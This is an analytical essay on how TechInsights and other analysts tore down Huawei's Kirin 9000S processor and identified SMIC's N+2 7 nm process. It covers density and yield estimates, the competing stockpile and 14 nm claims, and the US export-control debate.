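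A laboratory can also look inside the package before opening it. *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, by the research firm Yole Group, describes how the firm later analysed the same processor with computed tomography, which combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. The picture shows how the parts of the package fit together but is much too coarse to show transistors.

Next, the laboratory exposes the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, by dissolving the package with chemicals or removing it mechanically. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) calls this step decapsulation. TechInsights removed the epoxy and measured the die at 107 square millimetres, 2 percent larger than the Kirin 9000's 105.

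The 2 percent difference in area between the two Kirins is large enough to measure. It corresponds to about 1 percent along each side, or 0.1 mm, and TechInsights reports die dimensions to the nearest 0.01 mm. Where the measurement starts matters more. The Kirin 9000S measures 10.50 by 10.23 mm (107.4 square millimetres) between its die seals, the protective rings around the edge of the circuitry, and 10.66 by 10.39 mm (110.8 square millimetres) across the full piece of silicon. Comparing the full size of one chip with the seal-to-seal size of the other would introduce an error larger than the real difference between them.

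Die size can show that two chips are different designs but not which node they were made on, because a designer who moves to a coarser process can keep the area the same by leaving out parts of the design. Huawei apparently did this. The Kirin 9000 had three cores for neural-network calculations, two large and one small. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the phone chips SMIC made on N+2 had one of each, probably to save area.

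TechInsights also used "various identifying features on the die" to attribute the chip to SMIC, and Hutcheson called them fingerprints of SMIC's manufacturing process. Neither said publicly what the features were, so outsiders could not check this part of the identification. On chips in general, such features can include lettering in the metal layers, the scanner's alignment marks, and the design of the seal ring. They are better evidence than printing on the package because the factory makes them with the same masks as the circuit, so disguising them would require changing the masks.

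### Measuring the transistors

For the next step, laboratories use a scanning electron microscope, because visible light cannot separate details much closer together than about 200 nm, and three gates of a 7 nm process fit into that distance. The microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface, and detectors collect the electrons that come back. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, different detectors suit different layers. Electrons that bounce back from within the material distinguish metal from the insulation around it, while the low-energy electrons that the beam knocks out of the surface show its relief, which is more useful for imaging gates.

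To measure a chip's manufacturing process, the laboratory cuts through the die and examines the cross-section. *CRESS* (2026), a paper on attacks that use reverse engineering, reports that a cross-section reveals the technology node, the materials and the geometry. For the smallest features, analysts prepare a very thin slice and pass the beam of a transmission electron microscope through it.

Ahmad and Wagner, who work in SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory in Oregon, cut chips in two directions at right angles. A cut across the fins shows the fins, the height of the standard cells and the even-numbered metal layers. A cut across the gates shows the gate pitch and the odd-numbered metal layers. Chip engineers number the layers upwards from metal 0, the one nearest the transistors, and the wires in each layer usually run at right angles to those in the next. Analysts can reduce the error in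 a pitch by measuring across many repeats. If they measure ten gate pitches as 630 nm and are off by 5 nm, the calculated pitch of 63 nm is off by only 0.5 nm.

The laboratory can also identify materials with energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy. Each element gives off X-rays of characteristic energies when electrons hit it, so the laboratory can map where the metals and insulators are. This map can also correct a misreading of the images. On a later SMIC chip, Ahmad and Wagner found rows that alternated between three fins and five, and took them for an unusual kind of logic cell. The X-ray map showed that they had cut through a block of memory next to the logic.

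The last step is to compare the measurements with a database of technologies, which *CRESS* notes can lead an analyst to a specific process. The database should ideally include measurements of actual chips as well as published figures, because the two don't always agree. WikiChip gives TSMC's 7 nm process a fin pitch of 30 nm, while Ahmad and Wagner say that 33 nm is usual for its dense cells. They measured 34 nm on a chip made on N6, a successor that they say kept the same pitches. They also measured about 43 nm for a metal layer whose pitch should have been about 40 nm, and attributed the difference to sparse wiring in that part of the chip. One pitch that is off by 3 or 4 nm could fit several processes, so the analyst needs several pitches that all fit the same one.

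TechInsights first measured the Kirin 9000S die and found that it was more advanced than SMIC's 14 nm process but had larger features than the 5 nm chips the company had examined. The company then measured the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the pitches of the lower metal layers, and concluded that the chip had 7 nm features.

TechInsights identified the 7 nm process as SMIC's N+2 by comparing the chip with the N+1 chip it had examined in the MinerVa miner. Hutcheson explains that the Kirin 9000S had shorter standard cells with a smaller area. He attributed them to design-technology co-optimisation, in which engineers adapt the process and the circuit layouts to each other to save space without necessarily shrinking every pitch. SMIC never confirmed that it had made the chip, so the N+2 label is TechInsights' inference, but a safe one because the process is denser than N+1 and has features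 characteristic of SMIC's manufacturing.

The images could not show whether SMIC had used EUV light. Ahmad and Wagner can tell double patterning from quadruple patterning in a cross-section, but they don't assign any layer to EUV, even on the N6 chip, which TSMC makes partly with EUV. TechInsights presented the Kirin 9000S as evidence of what Chinese chipmakers could do without EUV. The conclusion that SMIC had not used EUV depended on the export record, which showed that ASML had never delivered SMIC's EUV machine.

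### Why the phone chip proved more than the miner

TechInsights had shown in 2022 that SMIC could make 7 nm features. In a September 2023 notice, TechInsights explained why a phone processor would be a bigger milestone, emphasizing embedded SRAM, the dense on-chip memory that the MinerVa chip almost entirely lacked.

Ahmad and Wagner's figures for the Kirin 9020, which SMIC made on N+2 a year later, give an idea of how much SRAM a phone processor needs. The chip's two largest shared caches hold 10 and 8 mebibytes, or about 151 million bits. At six transistors per bit, these caches alone need more than 900 million transistors. For half of the chips to have no faulty bits in these caches, at most about one memory cell in 220 million could fail (0.69 / 151 million). Designers include spare rows and columns to replace some faulty cells, so the real requirement is less severe.

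SMIC seems to have made the task easier by using large memory cells. Ahmad and Wagner say the cells on N+2 were bigger than those on comparable 7 nm-class processes. Their estimate for N+3 and the shrink they report from N+2 to N+3 imply that the densest N+2 cell was about 0.032 µm², compared with 0.027 µm² on TSMC's first 7 nm process.

The Kirin 9000S also has its 5G modem on the same die. James writes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that this put the chip level with Qualcomm's processors in features and a step ahead of Apple, which still used separate modem chips. Huawei had not mentioned 5G at launch. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro ALN-AL00 Smartphone* reports that the firm's radio team tested the phone and found it capable of 5G, though apparently not of the latest version of the standard.

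The modem is mainly evidence of Huawei's design skill, since TSMC had already made a Kirin with an integrated modem in 2020. It is also some evidence about manufacturing, because a mining chip can work with a few dead circuits, whereas Huawei could not sell a 5G phone with a dead modem. The Kirin had many different blocks, and most of them had to work on every die. Hutcheson told Bloomberg that SMIC appeared to have "addressed yield-impacting issues in their 7nm technology". He inferred this from the kind of product SMIC had managed to make, and microscope images could not confirm it.

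### The deeper reports and the dimensions of N+2

TechInsights' statement of 4 September contained very few numbers. Over the autumn the firm sold more detailed reports to subscribers and published short summaries of them. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* includes a spreadsheet of the hundreds of steps needed to make the chip, which TechInsights' engineers worked out from the finished die. For another report, on the chip's transistors, they measured the electrical behaviour of individual transistors in one of the processor's cores. Such tests show how well a transistor works as well as how big it is, but they could not show how many chips SMIC had discarded, because TechInsights only had chips from working phones.

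According to the summaries, the chip has 13 metal layers, 12 of copper and a top one of aluminium. Yole Group also counted 13. TechInsights also describes two features that save space: a "6T library", in which each standard cell is six wiring tracks high, and a "single diffusion break", a narrow form of insulation between neighbouring cells.

The pitches themselves stayed behind the paywall. Ahmad and Wagner published the fullest public figures in June 2026, when they compared N+3 with N+2 and TSMC's N6. They give N+2's cell height directly, but its gate and metal pitches have to be calculated from the percentages by which they say N+3 shrank. For example, N+3's gate pitch is 57 nm, 9.5 percent smaller than N+2's, so N+2's is 57 / 0.905, or 63 nm. Some of the N6 figures below come from similar calculations.

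| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a dense standard cell | 252 nm | 240 nm |
| Metal 0 pitch | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Metal 1 pitch | 42 nm | 57 nm |
| Metal 2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm |
| Metal 3 pitch | 44 nm | 40 nm |

These figures agree with what TechInsights had found three years earlier. Cell height is measured in metal 2 tracks, so a 252 nm cell with a 42 nm track pitch is exactly six tracks high.

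The table also helps explain how SMIC managed without EUV. None of N+2's metal pitches is smaller than 40 nm, which a DUV scanner can reach with double patterning, so SMIC could have made all of the wiring without quadruple patterning.

### A density estimate

Transistor density combines several of these dimensions into one number. Ahmad and Wagner use a metric named after Mark Bohr of Intel, which averages two common standard cells. One is a NAND gate with two inputs, a small logic cell of four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, a much larger cell that stores one bit and has extra circuitry for testing. The NAND gate counts for 60 percent and the flip-flop for 40 percent, roughly to imitate the mixture in real logic:

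D = 0.6 × (transistors in NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in flip-flop / its area)

All cells in a library have the same height, and their widths are whole numbers of gate pitches. The area of a cell is therefore

A = n × gate pitch × cell height

where n is its width in gate pitches. If each cell has the same n and the same number of transistors in two processes, then both terms of the metric change in the same proportion, and density depends only on the gate pitch multiplied by the cell height. For N6 this product is 57 × 240 = 13,680 nm², and for N+2 it is 63 × 252 = 15,876 nm². Ahmad and Wagner give N6 a density of 107.7 million transistors per square millimetre, so for N+2

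D = 107.7 × 13,680 / 15,876 ≈ 93 million per square millimetre.

The same calculation for N+3 gives 113.4 million, the figure Ahmad and Wagner publish, so they probably made the same assumption about widths.

The assumption of equal cell widths could fail if one process needed more room between cells. A single diffusion break takes up one gate pitch and a double break takes up two. With single breaks, a NAND gate is typically three gate pitches wide. If SMIC had needed double breaks, the gate would have been four pitches wide and SMIC's density would have been a quarter lower. But TechInsights found single breaks in the Kirin 9000S, and Ahmad and Wagner found them in N6, so the assumption is reasonable, at least for the simpler cells. Flip-flops are more complicated, and SMIC's might be wider or narrower than TSMC's. The figure of 93 million is therefore an estimate that could be wrong by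 several percent.

WikiChip estimates that TSMC's first 7 nm process, N7, fits about 91 million transistors per square millimeter with dense cells. SMIC reached about the same density in 2023 as TSMC had in 2018, even though SMIC's gate pitch was longer and its cells were taller. Layout choices such as the single diffusion break can make up for looser pitches. TSMC raised its density by about 18 percent between N7 and N6 without changing the pitches.

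SemiAnalysis had come to a similar view soon after the teardown. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 12 September 2023) called N+2 "a true 7nm process in terms of density" and noted that its pitches differed from TSMC's.

A 5 nm process is much denser than N+2. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a hypothetical SMIC process with 138 million transistors per square millimetre would be on a par with TSMC's N5, which TSMC used to make the Kirin 9000. N+2 has 93 million. If Huawei had moved the Kirin 9000 to N+2 without changing the design, and everything on it had grown as much as the logic, its area would have gone from 105 to about 156 square millimetres (105 × 138 / 93). The Kirin 9000S has an area of 107 square millimetres, so it can't be the same design on a coarser process.

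### The 14 nm claim

Some people still disputed the identification. Minatake Mitchell Kashio, chief executive of the Tokyo research firm Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, told the South China Morning Post in September that SMIC had made the chip on its 14 nm process, with special techniques added to bring performance closer to 7 nm. He based this on Fomalhaut's own teardown. Sohail pointed out in *Kirin 9000S Was Made On Older 14nm Process, Says Research Firm Executive* that there was still no evidence for Kashio's claim.

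Kashio's claim could be defended as a description of how the chip was made, since SMIC probably made N+2 with much of the equipment it had bought for 14 nm, and multi-patterning is a special technique. But if the claim refers to feature size, it conflicts with TechInsights' measurements. It also conflicts with the figures Liang gave in 2020, according to which N+1 logic was already about 2.7 times as dense as SMIC's 14 nm, and the Kirin 9000S has even smaller cells than N+1.

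Benchmarks can't settle a dispute over which process node a chip was made on. Patel and colleagues compared a small processor core, Arm's A510, in the Kirin 9000S with the same core in a Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made on a 4 nm-class process. The two cores were about equal in speed and power consumption, although the processes were at least a generation apart. Patel and colleagues attributed this partly to the poor yield of Samsung's process. Someone judging by speed alone could as easily have concluded that the Kirin 9000S was a 4 nm chip as a 7 nm one.

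### The date code and the stockpile theory

In mid-October an anonymous tipster on X, RGcloudS, claimed that the processor was really the old Kirin 9000 with a new name. PhoneArena's *Tipster says 7nm Kirin 9000s made by SMIC is really 5nm Kirin* describes the evidence, a teardown photograph showing the number 2035 on the chip's package. Chip packages often carry a date code giving the year and week, so 2035 would mean the 35th week of 2020, from 24 to 30 August. TSMC was allowed to supply Huawei for about two more weeks after that. RGcloudS thought that Huawei had stockpiled TSMC's chips and "successfully pranked the whole world", as Gizmochina (2023) quoted the tipster on 15 October.

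The idea that the chip came from a secret stockpile had some basis. Huawei had stockpiled chips in 2020, and Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics had mentioned the possibility in early September, although Zhang thought SMIC had most likely made the chip with DUV machines.

RGcloudS's estimate that Huawei could have stockpiled 142 million chips in three months is hard to believe. At about 600 chips per wafer, that would take nearly 240,000 wafers even if every chip worked, or about 80,000 a month, on a process that was new that year and that Huawei shared with Apple. Huawei also used Qualcomm chips limited to 4G in the Mate 50 and P60, its flagship phones before the Mate 60 Pro, which makes little sense for a company with a huge stockpile of its own 5G processors.

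The measurements showed that the chip was not a Kirin 9000. A Kirin 9000's pitches would have matched those of TSMC's N5, but TechInsights had found larger features than on any 5 nm process it had examined. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* also describes a different floorplan from the Kirin 9000's, with processor and graphics cores designed by Huawei. Patel and colleagues identified Arm A510 cores in the chip, and Arm did not announce the A510 until 2021. Huawei could conceivably have had early access to the design, but it is very unlikely to have had a finished chip with those cores in August 2020.

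Huawei later released a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a 5 nm chip called the Kirin 9006C, which led to speculation that SMIC had already reached 5 nm. The package carried the number 2035, as the Kirin 9000S's had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC*. TechInsights opened it and concluded that, unlike the Kirin 9000S, this chip was made by TSMC. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that the die had the same metal layers and process node as the TSMC-made Kirin 9000, and that the package did date from week 35 of 2020.

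| | Kirin 9000S (Mate 60 Pro) | Kirin 9006C (Qingyun L540) |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the package | 2035 | 2035 |
| Dimensions on the die | Coarser than 5 nm | Match TSMC's N5 |
| Floorplan | New | Same as the Kirin 9000 |
| Manufacturer | SMIC | TSMC |

Both packages carried the same number, but the measurements distinguished the two chips. The comparison also weakens the suspicion that TechInsights found SMIC's process in the Mate 60 Pro because it expected to. The laptop chip would have been an even bigger story if SMIC had made it, but TechInsights reported that it was old stock.

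It is unclear why Huawei printed 2035 on a new chip. It may have wanted to mislead people or may have kept an old marking. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* found similar package markings on the Kirin 9020 in 2024, when nobody could have mistaken the chip for a 2020 product.

### Whose factory it was

On 5 September Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, argued that Huawei had probably bought technology and equipment from SMIC and made the processor itself. Lee assumed that TechInsights had compared the structure of the die with that of earlier SMIC chips. He called this "technically sound" but thought it did not legally prove that SMIC had made the chip. The South China Morning Post, which interviewed Lee, knew of no public evidence that Huawei had bought such technology from SMIC.

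Lee's positive case was weak. It relied on SMIC's record of complying with US rules and its statement that it had stopped developing N+1 and N+2, which a company in its position would have made whether or not it was true. The logical point is still sound, because a laboratory can identify a process from pitches and cell heights, but engineers can take that process to another factory. Yole Group confirmed that the chip was fabricated differently from the Kirin 9000, but wrote only that it had "assumed" the process was SMIC's N+2.

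The assumption was good in 2023, because no other company was known to have the process, but it has since become less safe. Ahmad and Wagner reported in 2026 that SMIC was licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. To identify the maker of a newer chip with N+2 dimensions, a laboratory would need to find marks specific to one company or factory.

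## The reaction and the dispute over yield and volume

The Kirin 9000S surprised people for different reasons. Some had not expected SMIC to make 7 nm features. Others knew it could, but had not expected it to make a complete phone processor. A larger group doubted that SMIC could make such processors by the million, and many still doubted it after the teardown.

### Who was surprised, and by what

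TechInsights had already found 7 nm features in the MinerVa miner in July 2022. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, nevertheless told Semafor that he was very concerned because of an "industry perception" that China had not reached 7 nm. Jim Lewis, a technology specialist at CSIS, told Semafor that the chip "shouldn't have been a surprise". He said tight export controls had not stopped other countries from developing satellites, computers and machine tools, and China had simply been faster. There was also a technical reason to expect the chip. As James points out, both Intel and TSMC had made 7 nm products without EUV.

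Warner's view is easier to defend if the miner's chip was not really 7 nm. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, an interview recorded soon after the launch, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put N+1 at about 10 nm and N+2 at about 7 nm. By those figures, the phone processor was SMIC's first true 7 nm chip. But TechInsights and SemiAnalysis had both described the miner's chip as 7 nm a year earlier, so their readers had been warned.

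It was more reasonable to doubt that SMIC could make a phone processor, because phone processors need dense memory and many kinds of circuit that the miner's chip lacked. TechInsights described N+2 as the most advanced non-EUV process it had found in commercial use at a Chinese foundry for a full system on a chip of this kind.

The American export controls of October 2022 came after the miner but before the phone. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a CSIS paper by Gregory Allen, explains why they did not stop SMIC. The company had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020 and already owned the equipment it needed. In 2021, according to Allen, it lacked the experience to run that equipment well enough to make complicated chips at scale. Export controls could make that experience harder to get by keeping away foreign engineers and spare parts, but they could not take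 back machines that SMIC had installed.

Allen called the chip "a legitimate breakthrough", but he was more surprised that so many American leaders seemed not to have expected it. Reports that Huawei would return to 5G with a 7 nm chip from SMIC had been so common in July that Chinese executives were commenting on them in public.

Others thought the chip showed little that was new. Hogan (2023), in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*, argued that Washington had greatly overstated its importance, because SMIC had been making 7 nm chips since 2022, if not 2021, before the October controls existed. Allen knew this too but concluded that the controls had so far failed. He said they were supposed to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14 nm by cutting off parts, maintenance and advice, but SMIC's best process had improved instead. Hogan considered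 even a freeze at 14 nm unrealistic and asked only whether the controls had slowed SMIC down. She thought they had, because SMIC probably couldn't mass-produce the chips.

Hogan's verdict therefore depended on volume, which outsiders knew least about. Her main evidence was that the Mate 60 Pro had sold out almost at once, suggesting a small inventory. But a phone sells out whenever demand exceeds stock, so Huawei could have had a hundred thousand phones or several million. Chinese commentators did not know either. China Policy's *Huawei phone sparks speculation on chip breakthrough*, which summarises reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin, lists yield, cost and production at scale among the open questions.

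### The American government's response

The US government first responded publicly on 5 September, the day after Bloomberg published TechInsights' finding. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, declined to comment on the chip until the government had "more information about precisely its character and composition", according to the South China Morning Post.

On 14 September ten Republican members of the House, four of them committee chairs, wrote to Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Leads House Chairs Urging Action Against Huawei and SMIC* (2023)). They said they were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by the bureau's inability to write and enforce effective rules, and they wanted it to cut off Huawei and SMIC completely.

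Huawei had released the phone while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. At a House hearing on 19 September, Representative Darrell Issa told her that she had been "bushwhacked" and that China had proved it could make 7 nm chips. According to the House transcript, Raimondo replied that the announcement had upset her and that the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale".

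Raimondo said that her department had no evidence that SMIC could make the chip by the millions. She did not dispute that SMIC had made the chip or say that it was unable to make millions. Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch wrote in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* that she had "confirmed" suspicions that export controls were limiting SMIC's production. But a lack of evidence would confirm this only if the government could have detected large-scale production, and Raimondo did not say how it would have done so.

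In October Raimondo called reports of the chip "incredibly disturbing" and told a Senate hearing that she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim, 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*). Thea Kendler, another senior Commerce official, doubted that SMIC could make enough chips for Huawei without modern tools. Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips* objected that Huawei was planning to sell tens of millions of phones in 2023 and 2024. That plan is evidence of what Huawei expected, but it doesn't prove that SMIC could supply the chips.

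The official position had changed little by March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Commerce officials had still seen no evidence of production at scale. Estevez told Congress that SMIC was using a "low yield process" that no commercial company could sustain. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that he expected the process to deteriorate as SMIC's tools aged.

A month later Raimondo changed her argument, telling *60 Minutes* that the export controls were working because the chip was "years behind what we have in the United States" (Quartz). Hawkins and Diaz (2024), in *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have,'*, reported that she saw this gap as a success for the Biden administration. The gap was real, since TSMC had begun volume production at 7 nm in 2018 and had since moved on to 3 nm. But American companies had those newer chips made in Taiwan. Patel had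 pointed out in September that Intel 7, the best process on which Intel was then selling chips, was about level with SMIC's. The gap also didn't show whether SMIC could make 7 nm chips in large numbers.

By August 2024, when Sullivan visited Beijing, US officials were describing the phone as technically underwhelming and more of a propaganda tool (BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024)). The government had taken it more seriously in late 2023, when the Commerce Department sent dozens of letters to American suppliers suspending their permission to sell to SMIC's most advanced factory, according to *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (2024).

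There seems to be no official public account of what American intelligence agencies knew before the launch. Allen took the reactions of Sullivan and Congress as a sign that leaders weren't getting good intelligence about Chinese chipmaking. He hoped that the agencies had the information but had failed to pass it on, and he acknowledged that they might know more than the government was saying.

Sullivan's request for more information is weak evidence either way, because an official who knew about the chip from secret sources might well have said the same. Warner's remark is slightly stronger evidence, because he oversaw the intelligence agencies yet referred to what the industry believed, but he could not have quoted a classified briefing to a journalist. The public record supports only the conclusion that some senior officials and legislators were surprised by something the trade press had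 predicted.

### Estimating yield from outside

One phone was enough to establish that SMIC could make 7 nm features and a complete processor, because TechInsights measured the features and the phone worked. Yield and volume remained unresolved because no one could tell from a phone how many wafers SMIC had processed or how many chips it had thrown away.

Estimates of SMIC's yield in late 2023 ranged from 10 percent to well above 50 percent. Schleich and Reinsch wrote that it could be as low as 15 percent, because multi-patterning is difficult and occupies the scanners for longer. But that difficulty alone doesn't establish a specific yield. TSMC also used DUV, and CSIS reports that TSMC's early 7 nm production had already reached a 76 percent yield in 2017. Allen's industry sources put SMIC's yield at roughly 50 percent. According to Hogan, some research firms estimated less than 50 percent,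 while TechInsights analysts expected more because the chips they had examined were in good condition.

Patel and colleagues made the most detailed case for a good yield, while admitting that none of it was "bullet proof". They began with hearsay from China that SMIC had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, around twice as many as TSMC had on its N5 and N6 processes. For the Kirin's 107 square millimetre die, the formula for random defects gives

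Y = e^(−0.14 × 1.07) ≈ 0.86

or 86 percent. This is an upper limit on the real yield, because it leaves out chips that function but are too slow or use too much power. Engineers call the share that meets its speed and power targets the parametric yield. Patel and colleagues considered it the more important figure and did not know what it was.

They also looked at TechInsights' images. Patel told ChinaTalk that metal lines and fins tend to be wavy when a process is yielding badly, and SMIC's were fairly straight. This is reasonable evidence that SMIC controlled its patterning well, at least on the chips in the images. It is much weaker evidence about stray particles, missing connections and other faults that ruin a whole chip, because chips with those faults never reach a phone.

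Their last argument used speed tests that owners of the phone had posted online. A manufacturer with a poor parametric yield can sell chips that it would otherwise reject, but then phones of the same model perform differently. Patel and colleagues had seen the performance of a Qualcomm chip, which Samsung made on a troubled process, vary by more than 10 percent between devices. The Kirin 9000S seemed to vary much less, although nobody had yet tested many phones under controlled conditions.

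Huawei could have obtained the same consistency by keeping its standards high and throwing away more chips. An ordinary company would be reluctant to do this, but Huawei had few other sources of 5G processors and could count on state support. The speed tests therefore suggest that the process wasn't so bad that Huawei had to sell every working chip, but it could still have been mediocre.

Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, guessed in its 2023 piece *Huawei's Breakthrough* that the yield was "not a complete joke", because a serious company had more to lose than to gain from launching a phone and selling only a few thousand at an enormous loss. But he also thought Huawei might have hurried the launch to persuade the Chinese government to keep paying for advanced chipmaking.

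A low yield would have cost less than some of the commentary implied. Allen assumed that Huawei might pay $10,000 per wafer, similar to what Apple had paid TSMC for 7 nm production. With 600 chips on a wafer, a working chip would cost about $33 at a yield of 50 percent and about $111 at 15 percent. Fomalhaut, the Tokyo firm whose chief executive had claimed that the Kirin was a 14 nm chip, estimated in 2022 that Apple was paying $110 for each of its 4 nm processors.

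SMIC's wafers may well have cost more than $10,000 to make, but even a bad yield would not necessarily have made the chip too expensive for a flagship phone. Estevez may have been right that a normal foundry would not run such a process, but Huawei could still have sold millions of phones. The number of wafers would have limited sales more than the cost of the chip. Allen's sources said SMIC could process 35,000 FinFET wafers a month in 2023 and was using about a third of that capacity for 7 nm.

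### What the shipments showed

Huawei provided better evidence about volume on 13 October 2026, when Xu Songyu, who manages its phone-chip products, told a meeting in Shanghai that the company had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023 (Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026)). Other outlets changed the wording. VnExpress' *Huawei vượt mốc sản xuất 100 triệu chip Kirin* (2026), for instance, reported the figure as 100 million chips.

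Huawei's total is also not a count of phones with SMIC's 7 nm processors. "Products" could include tablets and laptops, and at least one laptop from this period, the Qingyun L540, contained a Kirin chip that TSMC had made in 2020. The total also includes newer chips that SMIC made on N+3. Huawei also had an obvious interest in announcing a large number.

Even with a generous allowance for all this, the total is far above the lowest forecasts. If only half of the products had 7-nanometre-class chips from SMIC, the company would have supplied an average of about 16 million a year. In 2023, some research firms forecast only about 2 to 4 million chips.

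The total also provides a test of the yield estimates. The table assumes that SMIC made 100 million chips the size of the Kirin 9000S in the 37.5 months from the launch to Xu's announcement, with 600 on each wafer. The defect densities use the same formula as above.

| Estimate from 2023 | Yield | Defects per cm² | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentators whom Patel and colleagues disputed | 10% | 2.15 | 44,000 |
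| Schleich and Reinsch's low case | 15% | 1.77 | 30,000 |
| Allen's industry sources | 50% | 0.65 | 8,900 |
| Patel and colleagues' defect density | 86% | 0.14 | 5,200 |

A third of 35,000 wafers is about 11,700 a month, which would have been enough at a yield of 50 percent. At 10 percent, Huawei would have needed 44,000 wafers a month from the start. SemiAnalysis later estimated that SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below would only reach 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, and SMIC was also making AI chips. A yield of 10 percent for all three years is therefore very unlikely. Even if only half of the products count, that yield would require 22,000 wafers a month, nearly twice what Allen's sources thought SMIC was using for 7 nm in 2023.

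The calculation can't show what the yield was when Raimondo spoke in September 2023, because Xu gave no annual figures and SMIC's yield may have started low and improved. TrendForce (2024) repeated a rumour, which had come through two other outlets, that poor yields had forced Huawei to reserve its newest processor for the more expensive versions of the Mate 70, the Mate 60's successor. The rumour called the processor a Kirin 9100 made on a 6 nm process. TechInsights found a Kirin 9020 in the Mate 70 Pro+, and SMIC had made that chip on N+2, so the rumour's claim about yields deserves little weight.

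Some optimistic forecasts must also have been too high. CSIS cited projections that Huawei would sell about 40 million phones in 2023, half of them with the new chip, and 60 million in 2024, most or all with processors from SMIC. That would have made nearly 80 million phones with SMIC chips by the end of 2024 and left little more than 20 million for the next 21 months. But figures from the market-research firm IDC in Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) show that Huawei's shipments grew 19.4 percent year over year in the second quarter of 2026, when it led the Chinese market with a 22.6 percent share. In a country that buys well over 200 million phones a year, that share means more than 10 million phones in one quarter.

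### AI chips and the 2025 estimate

American officials were still giving low estimates of Chinese production in 2025, this time for AI processors. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor at the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. Some analysts had considered far higher output possible. Patel and colleagues had calculated in 2023 that 30,000 wafers a month, at a yield of 50 percent, would be enough for more than 10 million dies a year the size of Nvidia's H100.

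The two figures do not directly conflict, because Patel and colleagues were describing a factory that made only AI chips, whereas Huawei had to choose between AI chips and phone chips. Patel and colleagues' calculation implies about 60 AI dies on a wafer. Even if only 10 percent of these worked, producing 200,000 dies in a year would take fewer than 3,000 wafers a month, or fewer than 6,000 if each processor combined two dies. Kessler's estimate would therefore have been compatible with SMIC making tens of millions of phone chips at the same time.

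The AI figure could in principle help indicate the yield, because large dies are much more sensitive to defects. On a process where half of all Kirin chips work, only about 0.6 percent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of an H100, would be free of random defects. At Patel and colleagues' defect density, about 33 percent would be. Designers narrow this difference by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, but it would remain large.

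An outsider would also have to know how many wafers SMIC had set aside for AI chips and whether Huawei had enough of the fast memory they need. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei needed at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies, and it forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would grow to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If Kessler was right about 2025, SMIC may have been struggling to make large dies, or Huawei may have used most of the wafers for phones.

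## Later teardowns that tested claims about who made a chip, 2024 and 2025

Kessler's estimate concerned what Huawei could make, but outsiders mostly see the products it sells. The processor in a new Huawei product may come from SMIC's newest process, an older SMIC process, or a foreign foundry that made it years earlier. Many outsiders underestimated SMIC before the Mate 60 Pro and often overestimated it afterwards. TechInsights, which had confirmed the 7 nm process, repeatedly had to refute rumours of a 5 nm one.

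### A laptop chip from 2020

In late 2023, Huawei released the Qingyun L540, a laptop with a 5 nm processor called the Kirin 9006C. SMIC was rumoured to have made the chip, which would have meant that the company had raised its transistor density by almost half within a few months of the Mate 60 Pro's launch. Bloomberg again commissioned a teardown from TechInsights. On 5 January, Bloomberg's *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024) reported that TSMC had made the chip in 2020, around the time that sanctions cut Huawei off.

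TechInsights called this the quickest turnaround in its team's history, although it had needed only 24 hours for the Mate 60 Pro's processor. It had already examined the Kirin 9000, which helped because, as it later wrote, both processors used the same TSMC die. An analyst who has already examined a matching chip only has to show that the two dies are the same, whereas TechInsights had to work out the Kirin 9000S's unfamiliar process from its dimensions.

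The finding also showed that the stockpile theory had been partly right. RGcloudS was wrong about the phone, but Huawei had kept some TSMC processors for more than three years, so the laptop's release date did not indicate when TSMC had made the chip.

### New processors on the same process

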